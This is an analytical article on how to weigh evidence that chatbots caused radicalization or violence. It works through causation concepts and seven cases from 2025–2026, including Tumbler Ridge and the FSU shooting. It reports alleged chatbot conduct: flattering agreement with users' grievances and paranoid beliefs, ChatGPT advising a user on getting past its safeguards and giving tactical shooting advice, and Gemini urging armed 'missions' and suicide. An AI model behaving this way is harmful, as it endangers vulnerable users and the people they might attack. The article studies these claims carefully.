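# Judging evidence that an AI system caused someone's radicalization or violence

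## What does it mean to say that an AI system caused someone's violence?

Since 2021, investigators, bereaved families and journalists in several countries have traced acts of violence partly to the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language. The chatbots in dispute run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to generate more of it. They include general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and companion apps such as Replika, which simulate a friend or partner. In September 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported 30 new suits against the company over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia alone.

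People draw opposite conclusions from the same conversations. After prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). An OpenAI spokesperson, Kate Waters, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime". She also said that the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources and encouraged nothing illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*).

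Uthmeier and Waters are partly addressing different questions, because a chatbot can supply useful facts or encourage someone without doing the other. To judge whose position the evidence favours, one first has to settle what kind of outcome is in question, what counts as a cause of it, and which contribution the chatbot is alleged to have made.

### Radical opinion and violent action

Most of the people in these cases are lone actors, meaning that they planned or carried out an attack without direction from a group. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* reproduces a definition by Liem and colleagues that includes pairs and trios, provided that no outsider supports the preparation or directs the decision. Lone actors still take ideas from like-minded writers and charismatic leaders, online and in person, as *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* points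 out. They also do not need a political cause. Some researchers prefer the wider term "lone actor grievance-fuelled violence", discussed in *The role of grievance in fatal family violence*, because people who attack over a purely personal grievance resemble lone terrorists in important ways.

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to accept violence for a cause or to take part in it. Researchers have never agreed on which of these two outcomes the word should refer to. Peter Neumann has called this the field's "principal conceptual fault line", a phrase that *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* also uses. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) separate the two outcomes into an opinion pyramid and an action pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people indifferent to a cause, through those who sympathize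 with it and those who justify violence for it, to those who feel a personal moral duty to be violent. The action pyramid rises from the inactive, through legal activists and people who break the law, to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels on either pyramid, and a high position on one does not imply a high position on the other.

Very few people with radical ideas act on them. The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko say that 99% never do. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, the protocol for a review of risk factors, puts the share who act at "arguably less than 1%", but it cites McCauley and Moskalenko, so the two estimates are not independent. In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) used a poll in which 17% of American adults endorsed a central belief of that conspiracy theory to estimate that about 36 million people held it. By late February 2021, 56 QAnon followers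 had committed ideologically motivated crimes, including the breach of the US Capitol. That is roughly one person in 640,000. The ratio is only an illustration, because agreeing with a strange sentence in a poll is a weak sign of radical opinion and the offenders were counted only weeks after the Capitol riot, but no plausible correction would close the gap between the number of believers and the number of offenders.

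People also join in violence out of love for a friend, for status or excitement, or because small steps led to larger ones, and some of them have no radical ideas at all. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that radical opinion is neither necessary nor sufficient for terrorist violence. They concede that lone actors are harder for their model to explain, because without a group, opinion can seem to lead directly to action. They answer that many lone attackers are isolated, depressed people with a grievance and experience of weapons, whose motives include escape and status as well as belief. They still have difficulty explaining a second, rarer type, the well-connected person who acts out of sympathy for victims.

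Evidence that a chatbot made someone's opinions more extreme concerns the opinion pyramid. Showing that the chatbot also moved that person towards an attack requires further evidence.

### What a cause is

Epidemiologists have definitions for causes that act only in combination, and these carry over well to violence. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a disease event as something that preceded it and without which, other conditions being fixed, the event would not have occurred or would have occurred only later. Applying this definition to an attack means asking what the same person would have done if the chatbot had been absent or had behaved differently. Nobody can observe this, so every causal claim about a single attack relies on inferring what would have happened.

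The definition includes the words "only later", so if a man would have attacked in December anyway and his conversations brought the attack forward to June, the conversations were a cause of the June attack. Whether the chatbot counts as a cause may also depend on whether the comparison is with a world with no chatbot, one with a chatbot that refuses, or one in which the man uses a search engine. Waters's remark about public sources is a comparison of the last kind. Even if it is correct, the chatbot may still have made the answers quicker to find or easier to use.

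Rothman and Greenland use a light switch to show why people so readily settle on a single cause. Flipping the switch lights the room only if the power, wiring and bulb also work, yet people call the switch the cause because flipping it is the last step and the one they see. A chat log stands out in a similar way because it is recent, dated and in words. Older conditions are harder to see. In another of their examples, a person breaks a hip on an icy path partly because a head injury many years earlier had damaged their balance. The shoes, the wind and the missing handrail also contributed.

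This way of thinking yields three terms that public argument tends to blur:

- A sufficient cause is a complete set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome, with nothing superfluous in it.
- A necessary cause is a condition that belongs to every such set.
- A contributing cause (Rothman and Greenland say "component cause") is a condition that belongs to at least one of them.

Chatbot use is not sufficient for violence. The New Republic cites an OpenAI figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in 2025, and hardly any of the people who typed them attacked anyone. Nor is chatbot use necessary for violence in general, since lone attackers killed people long before chatbots existed. But a chatbot can still contribute to a particular attack that would have happened later, or not at all, without it.

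The shares of cases attributable to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of its cases. Without drinking, it would fall from 12 to 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both. The common reply that an attacker was "already ill" therefore does not refute the claim that a chatbot helped cause the violence, because both the illness and the chatbot might have been necessary. For the same reason, showing that the chatbot had an effect would not make the illness irrelevant.

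*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), part of the guidance that American judges use for scientific evidence, separates general causation (can this agent cause this harm?) from specific causation (did it do so in this individual?). Studies of groups can provide evidence of general causation. A lawsuit or an inquest also has to determine whether the agent harmed a particular person, and showing that it can cause such harm is not enough. Even the general question requires a precise description of the agent. Rothman and Greenland object that "smoking" is too vague a term until one gives the type of smoke, the manner and frequency of inhalation, and the duration. "Chatbot use" is even vaguer because it covers both ten minutes of help with a letter and eight months of nightly conversation with a simulated partner.

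### Four claims about one invented man

Suppose a man called Martin loses his job after a quarrel with a local official. He lives alone and talks to a chatbot most nights for eight months. He asks when the official's building is open to the public, and the chatbot gives the hours. He writes that such officials destroy people's lives, and the chatbot agrees. He stops phoning his sister, who used to argue with him about his grievance. In the sixth month the company's automated filter flags his messages, and an employee closes the account without telling the police. Martin opens another account. Two months later he attacks the official with a knife.

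"The chatbot caused it" could mean four things. First, it could mean that the chatbot supplied information. The relevant comparison is with what Martin would have done if he had used a search engine, or if the chatbot had declined to answer. To judge this claim, an investigator needs the logs, Martin's other searches, and some sign that the attack depended on what the chatbot told him. If it told him only opening hours that were on a public website, it contributed almost nothing. Such information typically changes how or when a determined person attacks, though sometimes the attack may not have happened without it. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions ever act.

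A different claim is that the chatbot strengthened a belief or an intention. The suspected feature is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, so the right comparison is the same eight months with a chatbot that disagreed. The log shows that the chatbot agreed with Martin, but not that its agreement changed him. Dated evidence from outside the conversations, such as messages to his sister or notes from a doctor, would help show how fixed his hatred was before the conversations began and whether it grew afterwards. Opinion and action are separate outcomes, so evidence that he came to hate the official more would not establish when or why he decided to use a knife.

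Someone might argue that the chatbot did more harm by replacing the company of people who would have objected, such as Martin's sister, than by anything it wrote. Research on targeted violence partly supports this. Would-be attackers often reveal their plans beforehand, and *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* reserves the term "leaking" for behaviour that third parties who might disapprove could observe in time to intervene. If Martin confides his plan only to a chatbot, no such person learns of it. But whether the chatbot
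displaced an objector depends on how he would otherwise have spent his evenings. It did if he would have phoned his sister, but not if he had already broken with her and would have talked to no one. Phone records and the sister's account are much better evidence of this than the chat log.

The remaining claim is that the company's staff saw danger and did not act. This could be true even if the chatbot had no influence on Martin. Testing whether the failure to act caused the violence means asking what would have happened if the employee had called the police. The evidence lies in internal records and in what the police could and would have done with the call. Such a claim is central to the Tumbler Ridge suits. As Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the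 police, which OpenAI denies. In a Florida State University case, the company has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether the company had a duty to warn is a legal question, separate from the causal question of whether a warning would have prevented anything, so a court could answer yes to one and no to the other.

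### Instrument or environment

Many of these disagreements reflect two general views of what a chatbot is. Michael Varga, a counterterrorism trainer at the US Department of Homeland Security, describes both in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026), an essay for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. On the instrument view, the danger starts with a user who already means harm and uses the chatbot as a tool. On the environment view, long and emotionally responsive conversation can itself shape a person's grievances and intentions, although neither the user nor the developer intends this. The claim about information fits the instrument view, while the environment view depends on the claims about strengthened belief and displaced company. The claim about failure to report danger is compatible with either view.

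Varga keeps the instrument view but adds the environment view, and sorts the known cases between the two, with the chatbot serving mainly as a planning aid in several. The New Republic goes further and describes chatbots that "do not merely assist radicalization but initiate it". Its leading example is Jonathan Gavalas, whose family alleges that Gemini sent him to attack Miami airport. Google describes the conversations as part of a lengthy role-play. Varga's clearest example of an environment is Tumbler Ridge, where the description of the chatbot's influence also comes from plaintiffs' complaints. For now, the view that chatbots do more than assist rests heavily on allegations that no court has tested.

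Varga proposes five mechanisms by which a chatbot might act as an environment. They are best read as hypotheses because, as Varga grants, some rest on documented properties of AI systems while others are "analytic extensions" of older ideas about radicalization and influence.

1. Sycophantic validation: developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement over truth. A user with a grievance then meets less resistance than friends or family would offer.
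2. Parasocial bonding: users grow attached to a conversational system, and the attachment comes to resemble the trust between an informant and an intelligence handler.
3. Incremental normalization: each session begins where the last one ended, so the user does not notice how far the boundaries of acceptable talk have moved.
4. Invisibility: the process unfolds in private, where the people and agencies that have interrupted earlier plots cannot see it.
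5. Perceived autonomy of beliefs: the chatbot reflects the user's own language and reasoning back, and the resulting beliefs feel self-made.

Some of these hypotheses are stronger than others. The tendency of AI systems to agree with users is documented, but the step from agreement to violence is conjecture. Varga supports that step by noting that few people with radical views ever act, partly because of social resistance, but the rarity of action does not by itself show what prevents it. The invisibility hypothesis concerns detection more than persuasion, and the conversations are not invisible to everyone, since a company can hold a complete written record of exchanges that no relative ever saw. The perceived autonomy hypothesis is the hardest to test. It predicts that users will deny being influenced, so a denial cannot count against it, and testing it would require some other measure.

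Varga also has a commercial interest in the question, which the essay's author note discloses. Varga founded Risk Analytics International and developed its product CATDAMS, which monitors conversations between people and AI systems for signs of manipulation and radicalization. The essay recommends that platforms monitor conversations across sessions. This interest is a reason to look for independent evidence of the mechanisms rather than to dismiss them. Varga also asks for such evidence and acknowledges that the present record consists mainly of case studies made after attacks and does not prove a single causal pathway.

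One reason for scepticism is that terrorists have mostly preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and readily available. As of May 2026, there was only limited evidence that generative AI had fundamentally changed terrorism or made terrorists much more capable, though language models do speed up some tasks, such as producing propaganda and researching targets. Radicalization remains a variable and largely social process, in which technologies often help but are rarely causes on their own. Decades of communication research also count against the idea that audiences simply absorb messages. People ignore most of what they see, and filter the rest through their existing beliefs and the people around them.

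These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots will turn large numbers of ordinary users into attackers, but they bear less directly on Martin. Research on mass media mostly concerns messages that reach many people at once, whereas Martin's chatbot answered him personally, every night, after he had stopped talking to the person most likely to contradict him. Also, if chatbots contributed to one or two additional attacks a year, terrorism overall would look much as it did before, but a chatbot would still have been a cause of those attacks.

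## What is established about the attacks linked to chatbots in 2025 and 2026?

Most of the public argument about chatbots and violence is based on seven cases, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In the case of the Florida State University shooting, a television station obtained the accused man's chat log from prosecutors. Until early December 2026, the only public evidence about the conversations that preceded the Tumbler Ridge shooting came from magazine articles that cited unnamed sources. In two other cases, a chatbot allegedly reinforced a delusion, and the main evidence comes from lawsuits.

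A chat log is the best evidence of what the user and the chatbot wrote. Police and court findings are nearly as good, because somebody with access to the devices has checked them. A company's statement deserves more trust when the company is admitting something damaging than when it is defending its product. Quotations in a lawsuit may be accurate, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose them. A press account is only as reliable as its sources, which reporters on these cases often cannot name.

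### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports eight victims. Hitchins' *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (2026) reports nine, which evidently includes the attacker.

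The best-established part of the record is OpenAI's own conduct, because the company disclosed it against its own interest. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

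O'Leary also conceded that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria, which allow for the possibility that a dangerous user never mentions a target, a means or a date. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months" before the letter, so some of it probably preceded the attack, but did not say whether anyone had reviewed accounts closed under the older test. O'Leary also acknowledged that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which the company's system for catching repeat offenders missed. Staff found it only after her name became public.

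Accounts differ on who decided in June 2025 not to alert the police. O'Leary mentioned only "human review". Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, reported in April that employees debated whether to notify the police and that company leaders decided against it. The Wall Street Journal had reported this first, and OpenAI later confirmed it. The plaintiffs' disputed allegation about the global affairs team goes further. The later events are not disputed. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

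Much less is certain about what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other. Mother Jones published excerpts in September and November 2026. The September article did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). The September article reported that OpenAI closed one account because she had asked about mass-killing scenarios set in a well-known shopping mall, and that on her second account ChatGPT advised her on getting past its safeguards and answered tactical questions about shootings. OpenAI did not respond to repeated requests for comment on that article. The November article quoted several unnamed people, who said ChatGPT praised a weapon accessory she had made and advised her on improving it.

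If the detail about the mall is accurate, it makes OpenAI's judgement in June 2025 look worse, because setting a scenario in a real place is one sign that someone is planning an attack. It does not show that the reviewers missed a plan to attack her former school. A scenario set in a famous mall could also have been a fantasy, and the reviewers had to decide whether it was a plan while knowing little about her beyond what was in the account.

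A judge has since given the excerpts some indirect support. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed and ordered their release on December 8, apart from the conversations about weapons and explosives. One of her reasons was that press coverage had already made many of the communications public, which she would be unlikely to say if the published excerpts were invented. Corley also described a central issue in the lawsuits as ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". She was describing what the parties dispute, not making findings about what ChatGPT did to the user. The Canadian Press reports the most disturbing exchange, about violent sexualized fantasies, as an allegation.

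Van Rootselaar's troubles began well before June 2025. Mother Jones describes suicidal thoughts, an involuntary hospital stay, drug abuse and heavy engagement with violent and extremist material online. She left school several years before the attack. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while under the influence of a hallucinogen. At one point police took guns from the house and later returned them, though the authorities say she did not use these guns in the attack.

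None of this shows an intention to attack a school, and no published account gives the date she first used ChatGPT. In these accounts, the earliest dated sign that she was thinking about mass shootings is the ChatGPT activity that OpenAI's system flagged. She may have fully formed the idea before discussing it with the chatbot, or it may have developed out of older troubles during their conversations. The complete logs could help show which is more likely, particularly if they include the months before the first violent message.

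Of the four causal claims, the claim that the company failed to act has the best factual support here. OpenAI saw the danger signs, assessed them, did not report them to the police and would now decide differently. It is much harder to say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew of the shooter. A report from OpenAI might have led them to connect the fire, the guns and the violent conversations, or they might have filed it and done nothing. Michael German, a former FBI agent interviewed by Mother Jones, pointed out that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have mishandled some of the reports they did receive.

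The claims about information and encouragement depend on the Mother Jones excerpts. Advice on tactics, if she used it, could have made the attack deadlier without making it more likely. ChatGPT's praise for a weapon accessory is closer to encouragement, but she had already made the accessory by then. On whether ChatGPT replaced human company, Dupré (2026) writes in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that it "appears to have been the teen's close confidant" in the months before the murders. That is a journalist's reading of another magazine's excerpts, and it doesn't show whether she would otherwise have confided in someone else.

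Another person faces an unproven charge of conspiracy to murder in connection with the case. If a court found that someone else helped prepare the shooting, Van Rootselaar would no longer fit the usual definition of a lone actor, and any estimate of the chatbot's contribution would have to account for that person's role.

Official inquiries have not yet produced findings on any of this. In July 2026 the RCMP called its investigation "active and ongoing", Hitchins reported. In September an RCMP spokesperson said every company asked for data had complied. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but OpenAI has asked a court to review the order to hand over certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

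### Florida State University, April 2025

The Florida case has the better record of what the chatbot wrote. WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, obtained the ChatGPT conversations of the accused, Phoenix Ikner, from a state attorney's office and compared them with the police timeline. Mother Jones reproduces the main results. Ikner had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens legally to school shooters, and asked when a campus building would be busiest. About three minutes before the first shots, he asked a practical question about his weapon. ChatGPT answered and offered to adapt the answer if he had a different model. The shooting killed two people and injured six others.

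This is good evidence for the claim about information. The last exchange cannot have given him the intention to attack, because he was already carrying a weapon and was minutes from firing it. It could still have affected what happened next. If ChatGPT had refused, he might have found the same answer through a search engine, fumbled, or lost his nerve. An answer that made the shooting happen even a few minutes sooner would count as a contributing cause, but it would explain very little about why he was there.

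The earlier conversations matter more for understanding his motives, but the published extracts contain less about them. They establish that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Mother Jones does not reproduce ChatGPT's replies to those messages, so readers cannot judge whether the replies consoled him, directed him to help or went along with his despair. The extracts also don't show when he began using ChatGPT or when he first asked it about shootings, so readers cannot tell whether he started using it before or after he had the idea of an attack.

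OpenAI has gone further in court than in Waters's public statement. It has sought to have three suits dismissed, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. On the weapon question, the published log is consistent with Waters's claim that the answers were factual, though the man had only three minutes and may not have had time to look elsewhere.

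OpenAI also says that it identified the account only after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, and that it then passed the information to the police. If so, nobody at the company had reviewed Ikner's messages and decided not to report them, as reviewers did with Van Rootselaar's. Anyone claiming that OpenAI failed to act would therefore have to argue that its detection system should have caught a combination of suicidal thoughts, questions about school shooters and questions about crowds.

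In August 2026 a survivor of the FSU shooting sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida's attorney general has also sued. Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, cites the shooting in a report which argues that AI tools are making mass shootings worse, according to WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026). The lawsuits, the news coverage and Everytown's citation all concern the same man and the same set of conversations, so they count as one case.

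In late March 2026, nearly a year after the shooting, the Mother Jones reporter also asked ChatGPT a question similar to Ikner's last one, about how to keep a rifle working reliably, and received a detailed list of advice. In early April the reporter repeated the question with a hint of rapid shooting, and ChatGPT added some encouragement. The test shows that ChatGPT could still give the kind of answer Ikner received, but a handful of prompts from one journalist cannot show how often this happens. A person who shoots for sport might also ask the same thing.

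### Three attacks in which the chatbot served as a planning aid

In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Mother Jones reports that he had used ChatGPT for feedback on his plans. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT had responded with information already on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. This statement corroborates that the exchanges took place, but only the log could confirm the warnings. Mother Jones does not say when he began using ChatGPT, though he presumably had some intention to carry out an attack by the time he asked about it.

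In May 2025 a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. Finnish authorities said that he had made hundreds of chatbot queries, some of them about earlier mass killings. Reports differ on how long he did this. Mother Jones, relying on a CNN report that cites court documents, says he used ChatGPT for "nearly four months" to prepare, while another article gives six months. The two figures may cover different periods, such as the time in which he sent relevant queries and the whole time he was planning. If he first showed signs of wanting to hurt someone five months before the attack, he was already using the chatbot by then according to the six-month figure, but not according to the four-month one. Both reports describe preparation, which begins after a person has at least started to consider violence. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case.

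There is less evidence about the attack in Palm Springs, California, where a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in May 2025 and died in the explosion. In a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, federal investigators stated that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They did not name the program, so no company has had to respond. The investigators had access to the bomber's records, which makes their statement more reliable than a press rumour, but it is one side's allegation in a criminal case and covers only his use of the program to get information.

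In all three cases, the chatbot's described contribution was to planning, which fits the view of the chatbot as an instrument. Showing that it also strengthened anyone's resolve would require publishing conversations from before the planning began.

### Two cases of alleged delusion

The remaining two cases would support a stronger claim if the allegations proved true. Both involve AI-associated delusions, which are delusional beliefs that arise or worsen during intensive chatbot use. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused them, unlike "AI-induced psychosis", which some clinicians use.

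In August 2025 a Connecticut man named Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had fuelled his paranoid beliefs, including that his mother had tried to poison him. ChatGPT reportedly told him that the supposed poisoning was a "betrayal". Mother Jones describes the suit as apparently the first to claim that ChatGPT encouraged a murder. The quoted reply is a clear instance of a chatbot agreeing with a dangerous belief about a person who was later killed, but it doesn't show when the paranoia began. If Soelberg already believed that his mother was poisoning him, the chatbot may have hardened the belief, made it more urgent or merely echoed it. OpenAI denies in general that its products cause harm.

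The Gavalas case is the only one in which the violent plan allegedly came from the chatbot. The wrongful death suit that Jonathan Gavalas's family filed in March 2026 alleges that Google's Gemini exploited his emotional attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions. According to the suit, he was armed on one of them and close to "executing a mass casualty attack" near Miami International Airport. He attacked nobody. The suit also alleges that Gemini later encouraged his suicide.

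In this account, the chatbot use came before any sign of violent intent. If the complete log confirms this, the case would be the most direct evidence yet of a chatbot starting someone towards violence. Google has called the conversations role-play and said that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are imperfect. The role-play explanation and the family's account could both be partly right, because a man can start a game knowing that it is one and lose sight of that over weeks, and a chatbot that stays in character may contribute to this. Checking whether that happened here would require reading all the conversations in order, not just the passages either side has chosen, and comparing them with what he told other people at the time.

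The Soelberg and Gavalas cases are relevant to whether a chatbot can strengthen a belief that leads to violence. They are much less relevant to political radicalization, in which people come to accept violence for a cause. Soelberg killed a relative over a private delusion, and Gavalas, according to the lawsuit, followed a fiction.

The table sets the seven cases side by side.

| Case | What the chatbot allegedly did | Causal claim this supports | Chatbot use and first sign of intent | Company's answer | Best available evidence |
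|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Gave tactical advice and praise; staff closed an account without telling police | Failure to act; information; perhaps strengthened intention | Start of use unknown; serious troubles by 2023; violent conversations by June 2025 | No "credible and imminent planning" seen; would refer the account today; apology | Company statement on the ban; press accounts with unnamed sources on the conversations |
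| Florida State University, April 2025 | Answered practical questions, one of them minutes before the shooting | Information | Start of use unknown; intent already present at the last exchange | Facts available elsewhere; no encouragement | Chat log from prosecutors, published in part |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Gave feedback on plans | Information | Start of use unknown | Public information, with warnings | Press account; company statement |
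| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Helped with preparation over four or six months | Information | Reported use was already preparation | No public comment | Press account of court documents |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Helped with research on explosives | Information | Start of use unknown | None; program unnamed | Investigators' allegation in a criminal complaint |
| Soelberg, August 2025 | Affirmed paranoid beliefs about his mother | Strengthened belief | Order unknown | General denial that its products cause harm | Untested lawsuit |
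| Gavalas, suit filed March 2026 | Sent him on armed missions and encouraged his suicide | Created or strengthened belief | Use came first, in the family's account | Lengthy role-play; safeguards imperfect | Untested lawsuit |

The best evidence supports the most modest claims. Prosecutors and investigators look for signs of planning because planning helps to prove a crime, so official records contain many practical questions but little of the months of ordinary talk during which a belief might have changed. The arguments for a deeper influence rely on plaintiffs, who have good reason to look for it but also stand to gain from finding it. Almost every row also lacks two dates that the companies know and outsiders mostly do not: when the account was opened and when its user first wrote about violence.

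### Threats and plots outside the famous cases

Some practitioners believe the public cases are a small part of the problem. For its April article, Mother Jones interviewed five leaders in threat assessment, the work of judging whether a person who worries others is likely to turn violent. They reported a rise in high-risk cases involving chatbots. One, who has psychiatric expertise, described about half a dozen recent cases, most involving a risk of violence at a company workplace.

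The same practitioner also thought that technical answers gave insecure people a feeling of power, which then drew them further in. If that is right, information is harder to separate from encouragement, because a purely factual answer can also strengthen someone's intention. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, uses the term "facilitated fixation" for the pattern in which a vulnerable person looks for validation of a grievance and finds in the same place the means to draw up a plan. Ringrose thinks some of these people could not have made such a plan on their own.

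These are experienced people who see cases that never reach the newspapers, including some in which no attack followed, so their accounts usefully complement the public record. But most of them spoke anonymously about confidential files, so outsiders can't check their interpretations or learn how many of their other cases involved no chatbot. A leading practitioner among them cautioned that individual examples do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence. The magazine also disclosed that its parent organization has sued OpenAI for copyright violations.

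One case from this wider field has reached a court. In March 2026 a Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. According to court documents, he relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. His plea establishes that he made the threats, but not whether he would have made them without the chatbot, because convicting him didn't require an answer to that question.

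The most systematic collection of cases so far is *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published on October 28, 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova count "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. A few lines later, they say they will analyze twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. They may have added a case late, or the two totals may follow slightly different definitions. The difference doesn't change the scale of the problem, but it would affect percentages, because each plot in a collection this small accounts for eight or nine percentage points.

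Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova studied the operational use of AI. They acknowledge that many militants and sympathizers already use generative AI to make and spread propaganda, but they don't examine that use. This limits what their collection of plots can show about how people become radicalized. It includes plots because the plotters used AI in connection with an attack, which normally happens after a person has accepted violence. It could therefore miss someone whom a chatbot helped to radicalize but who planned an attack without its help. Even a finding that all the plotters had used AI only for planning would be weak evidence about whether chatbots radicalize people.

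The ICCT's opening example shows how little is sometimes known about a plot when it is first counted. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. The police said the teenager "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning". The rest of the case remained confidential two months later. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say which system the teenager used, what for, or whether it mattered. The ICCT's plots also can't simply be added to the seven cases above, because the two lists may overlap. Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Palm Springs all fall within the ICCT's dates and regions.

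ICCT cites earlier publications on whether chatbots can start the radicalization process, including Varga's essay and one of its own. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova summarize this literature as explaining how chatbots' features "are designed to reinforce radicalisation processes". This claim is stronger than Varga's, because Varga does not say that developers designed chatbots to do this. The cited work offers hypotheses rather than a documented case of AI-led radicalization.

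The evidence that extremists use chatbots for practical purposes is firmer. The ICCT analysis cites a Cambridge University project that interviewed militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they used chatbots to improve their operations and used them "a lot". This is direct testimony from users, though they may exaggerate how advanced their methods are. They also belong to an organized group with trainers and written guidelines. A lone attacker has neither, so a chatbot might make more difference to them, or they might be less able to turn its answers into anything that works.

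## Why can a list of attackers who used chatbots not show that chatbots cause attacks?

The ICCT's collection and the seven cases above include only people who used AI and who carried out, planned or allegedly came close to an attack. To find out whether chatbot use makes an attack more likely, a researcher needs to know how many attackers used chatbots and how many did not, and the same two numbers for comparable people who attacked nobody. A list of attackers who used chatbots gives only the first of these four numbers, and better records of the cases on it would not supply the other three. The list would look the same whether chatbots had caused every attack on it or none, and even if they had also dissuaded other people from violence.

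Studying only people who committed the act, without comparing them to similar people who did not, is called selection on the outcome. Terrorism researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed.

### How terrorism research met the problem

*Lone-Actor Terrorism*, by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, reviewed 109 empirical sources on lone actors published between 2010 and 2020. Forty-nine of them examined a single case or a handful of cases, most often that of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Many of the larger samples also consisted entirely of terrorists, with no non-terrorists for comparison. *The Base Rate Study*, by Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), cites an earlier review of 50 empirical articles on factors associated with violent extremism, which found only six studies with a control group.

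Earlier research on the internet and terrorism closely parallels the present argument about chatbots. Kenyon and colleagues describe a study of 120 lone-actor cases in Europe, half of which involved some extremist activity online. The use of mainstream social media in these plots rose steadily from about 2004, when the platforms became established. Another team found that violent lone actors from 2006 to 2013 were more likely to have used the internet for planning than those from 1990 to 2005. But people in general also used the internet more over those years. Kenyon and colleagues call the growth in attackers' internet use unsurprising because the internet has become ubiquitous.

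They do think the internet matters to lone actors, as a place to reinforce their beliefs and learn tactics. The spread of a technology through the whole population explains why more attackers use it, but it may also affect some of them. Likewise, as more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used them, whatever effect chatbots have.

### The Base Rate Study

A base rate is how common a trait, behaviour or event is in the relevant population. Clemmow and colleagues set out to measure the base rates of supposed risk factors for terrorism, which they believed nobody had done before.

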